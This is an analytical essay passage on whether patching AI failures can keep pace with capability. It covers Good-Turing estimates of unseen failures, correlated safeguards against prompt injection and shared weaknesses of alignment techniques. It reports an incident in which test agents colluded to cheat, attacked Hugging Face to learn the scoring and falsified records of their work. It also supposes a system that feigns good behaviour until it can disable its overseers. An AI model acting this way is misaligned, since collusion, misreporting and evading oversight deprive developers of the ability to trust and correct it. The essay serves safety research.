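These methods require a failure that somebody can already define. For kinds nobody has found yet, a developer can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind from the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If users have reported 200 failures, and 30 of them are of kinds reported only once, then about

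$$\frac{30}{200} = 15\%$$

of the next reports should be of new kinds. The 30 are informative because each was a surprise when it arrived and nothing like it has arrived since. If most reports repeated familiar failures, there would be few such cases.

With only 200 reports, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which adapts the method to study invented facts, gives a bound on its error. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, an estimate from $N$ observations is off by no more than

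$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

For 200 reports and 95% confidence, the margin is about 36 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 51%. With 20,000 reports, the margin shrinks to 3.6 points. The bound is deliberately cautious and the actual error is probably smaller, but a developer shouldn't treat a drop from 15% to 10% as progress based on only a few hundred reports.

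The estimate also changes meaning after a repair. Suppose the developer eliminates every kind of failure in the first 200 reports and people use the chatbot as before. The developer should then expect about 30 reports in the next period, all of new kinds. The share of new kinds will have risen to 100% even though the chatbot has improved a great deal, so the developer should watch the number of new kinds as well as their share.

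The answer depends on how the developer defines a kind of failure. Thirty reworded versions of one jailbreak could count as thirty kinds or one. Reports also aren't a random sample of failures. Users readily notice gushing praise but may never notice one-sided advice, and thousands of people may report the same jailbreak after somebody publishes it. The estimate doesn't measure severity either, so one undiscovered kind could matter more than all the others together.

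Comparing two independent searches gives another estimate, which biologists use to count animals. If one team of testers finds $n_1$ kinds of failure, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ kinds are on both lists, the total is roughly

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If two teams each find 40 kinds of failure, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be 160, of which they have found 70. If the teams use the same methods, they will tend to find and miss the same failures, and the estimate will be too low. Two teams of AI agents running on the same model could find almost exactly the same kinds of failure and still miss most of those that exist.

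### Why layers can't simply be multiplied

A developer who can't eliminate every failure can put several safeguards around the model and hope that one catches what another misses. Suppose the email assistant has three layers of protection against prompt injection: the model's own training, a filter on incoming mail, and another model that reviews each action. Each fails to stop 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

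$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%.$$

But the layers may share a weakness. All three might have learned from similar collections of emails, for example, so an unfamiliar kind of email could get past each of them. Let such a common cause defeat every layer in 5% of attacks. For each layer to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail in about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. If those other failures are independent, all three layers fail together with probability

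$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 5\%.$$

With a shared weakness, all three layers fail together about 5% of the time. This is 50 times the rate for independent layers, although each layer performs the same in both cases when tested alone. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 5%, whereas halving the common cause would roughly halve it. The developer can detect the problem by running the same attacks against all the layers and counting how often the layers fail together.

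Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods for making advanced AI systems safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten if they always failed together. To see which is closer to the truth, they examined seven techniques and seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

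| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People's ratings guide training | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI rates answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers change a model's internal activations | 2 |
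| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, then trains on the results | 2 |

The three techniques at the top of the table are the easiest to add to current training, but they share five of the conditions under which they may fail. These are that capabilities advance in a large jump, that a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, that narrow training causes emergent misalignment, that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, and that good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. A company that used all three would therefore have less protection than if each technique failed under different conditions.

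Every technique except Scientist AI could fail under the last of those conditions. That condition is also the main uncertainty about repairs, since a repair may work only in situations like its training examples. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because together they cover almost all the other conditions. As far as they know, nobody has yet integrated debate into a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in theory, but they would probably make systems less capable or much more expensive, so companies have little incentive to use them.

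The counts are only a rough guide. Dung and Mai reached them by argument and call their analysis exploratory. They didn't estimate how likely each condition is, and one very likely condition could matter more than five unlikely ones. Some of their judgements are debatable. Their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or to collusion between AIs, but they write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. They left out monitoring and filters, which might fail under different conditions from training methods and so could be especially useful as extra layers.

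### The aviation comparison

Developers can't use any of these calculations to predict whether repairs will keep pace with more capable systems. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, argues that they probably will. He was responding to AI 2040, a plan to pause AI development at a high level of capability so that researchers could use the AI to work on alignment. He doubts that such research would find anything deep, and compares alignment to aviation safety.

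Decker points out that aviation has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue causes an accident, regulators require inspections, and that kind of accident becomes rare. Engineers also test new designs, build in redundancy and monitor for warning signs, so they needn't wait for a crash to find problems. He adds that nobody is working out how to keep flying saucers in the air, and that if somebody invents one, engineers will make it safe by the same methods. Decker expects engineers to make AI safe in the same way, partly because he thinks the techniques that make AI more capable also make it do what people want.

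Aviation's repairs may depend on more theory than this suggests. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes from the investigation of an engine failure. A fan blade had broken after 32,636 cycles of use because of a fatigue crack that began close to where engineers had predicted the greatest stress. Between 2017 and 2019, people found 15 other cracked blades on engines of the same type, after an average of about 33,000 cycles. Investigators who know why one blade broke can say which others are at risk. Decker is right that aviation had no grand theory of crashes, but engineers understood cracks well enough to extend a repair from one engine to the whole class. AI developers can seldom trace a failure this precisely.

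The essay reaches the opposite conclusion to Decker's. US aviation has had about one fatal accident a year over the last two decades, despite more than 44,000 flights a day, because the people in charge understand their systems and investigate every failure in detail. The essay argues that AI companies do neither, and that people couldn't learn by trial and error with a superintelligent system anyway.

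In a reply to Decker on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines Decker enslaved by slow-witted demons who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. Decker soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, stronger than they are, and expect more beatings to fix any new problems. Decker behaved well while he was weak, but that is very little evidence of what his copies will do once nobody can punish them.

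This would be a poor comparison if AI systems made only random errors, as aeroplanes do. Alexander's evidence that they don't comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on hacking problems. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board, agreed to cheat, and chose leaders. Hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, to try to learn how the test was scored. METR's investigation found 96 agents with falsified records of their work. At least one of the two models involved had been through ordinary alignment training, and the other probably had too.

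There was a warning in June when, according to Alexander, OpenAI noticed unusual traffic between agents and shut down the channel they were using without working out what was going on. In July the agents found another way to communicate. Closing the channel was purely a patch, because it stopped the observed case but didn't address whatever led the agents to cooperate.

Alexander also gives reasons not to read too much into this. He mentions a small body of research suggesting that misbehaviour learned from automatically scored tasks doesn't immediately spread to other settings. Companies can also stop giving agents impossible problems, which pushed these agents towards cheating. He worries less about one badly built test than about training as a whole, which he thinks could push models towards unintended goals even when developers do it competently.

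### Repairs and the next system

Alexander's demons illustrate an older prediction from Arbital that whatever developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably "break hard" at a much higher one. The reasons are the same as for patch resistance, and they grow stronger as a system gains options that its designers never had to block. Arbital adds that pressure to get a product running makes this worse, presumably because a patch that works today is tempting.

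The claim depends on the size of the jump. The research group AI Impacts spoke to four researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default". The four thought sudden jumps were relatively unlikely, according to the Alignment Newsletter, whose author was one of them. If capabilities grow gradually, repairs may fail a few at a time, and developers can replace them. But several ordinary improvements could have the same effect as a single large jump if nobody retests the repairs.

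The direct evidence is limited. Chen and colleagues showed that developers can reapply a repair method to a larger model, but not that an existing repair would last if the model were made larger. KataGo shows that a weakness can persist in a system that plays Go far better than people, though the attackers that exploited it were separate programs.

Decker may be right about some failures and Arbital about others. Aviation can learn from its failures because they are observable, survivable and informative about the next aircraft. A crash leaves wreckage and a flight recorder. The industry survives even if everyone on board dies, and the next aircraft contains the same metals under similar stresses.

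Much of the misbehaviour that developers repair today is similar enough for Decker's method to be reasonable. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI noticed within days, restored the old version, and applied what it learned when training GPT-5. Subtle failures are harder to observe. All 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favoured the user's leaning, and few users would spot that in a single conversation.

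The Hugging Face attack was survivable, and it showed that agents could cooperate on a scale that ordinary tests of one agent would miss. But OpenAI misunderstood its first sign, and the agents falsified records, which shows how failures can become harder to observe as systems become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the experts OpenAI brought in to investigate, judged that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. If she is even roughly right, developers may have few failures left to learn from before one they can't reverse.

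A system that would eventually be able to disable its overseers, and had a reason to behave well until then, would fail all three conditions. Its good behaviour would look like successful repair, and once it acted there might be no next system to apply the lesson to. Decker's method can't deal with this case. He predicts instead that it won't arise because alignment will happen by default, though Alexander hasn't shown that it will arise either. One commenter on Decker's post suggested that both sides expect future AI to be like current AI, but Decker thinks current AI is aligned and his critics think it isn't.

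Developers could collect evidence on this before they build such a system. The table lists observations that would favour either continued repair or waiting for a principled solution. A principled solution is a method with a known reason to work on failures nobody has seen, just as a parameterized query stops any text a customer types from being run as a command. The comparisons are fair only if testers keep looking equally hard for failures, since reports also become rarer when testers lose interest.

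| What to observe | Favours continued repair | Favours a principled solution |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of failure, for the same testing effort | Fewer in each period | As many as before, or more |
| Old repairs, rerun on a more capable model before anyone adjusts them | Most still work | Many fail at once |
| Neighbouring failures left out of a repair | Improve without extra refusals | Each needs its own repair |
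| Attacks run against every safeguard | Safeguards seldom fail on the same attack | One attack often defeats them all |
| Behaviour when a model has no sign that anyone is checking | Same as in tests | Worse than in tests |
| How developers discover serious failures | From small early cases whose cause they can find | From the harm itself, or from signs they had misread |
| Damage from the worst new failure | Limited and reversible | Growing with each generation of models |
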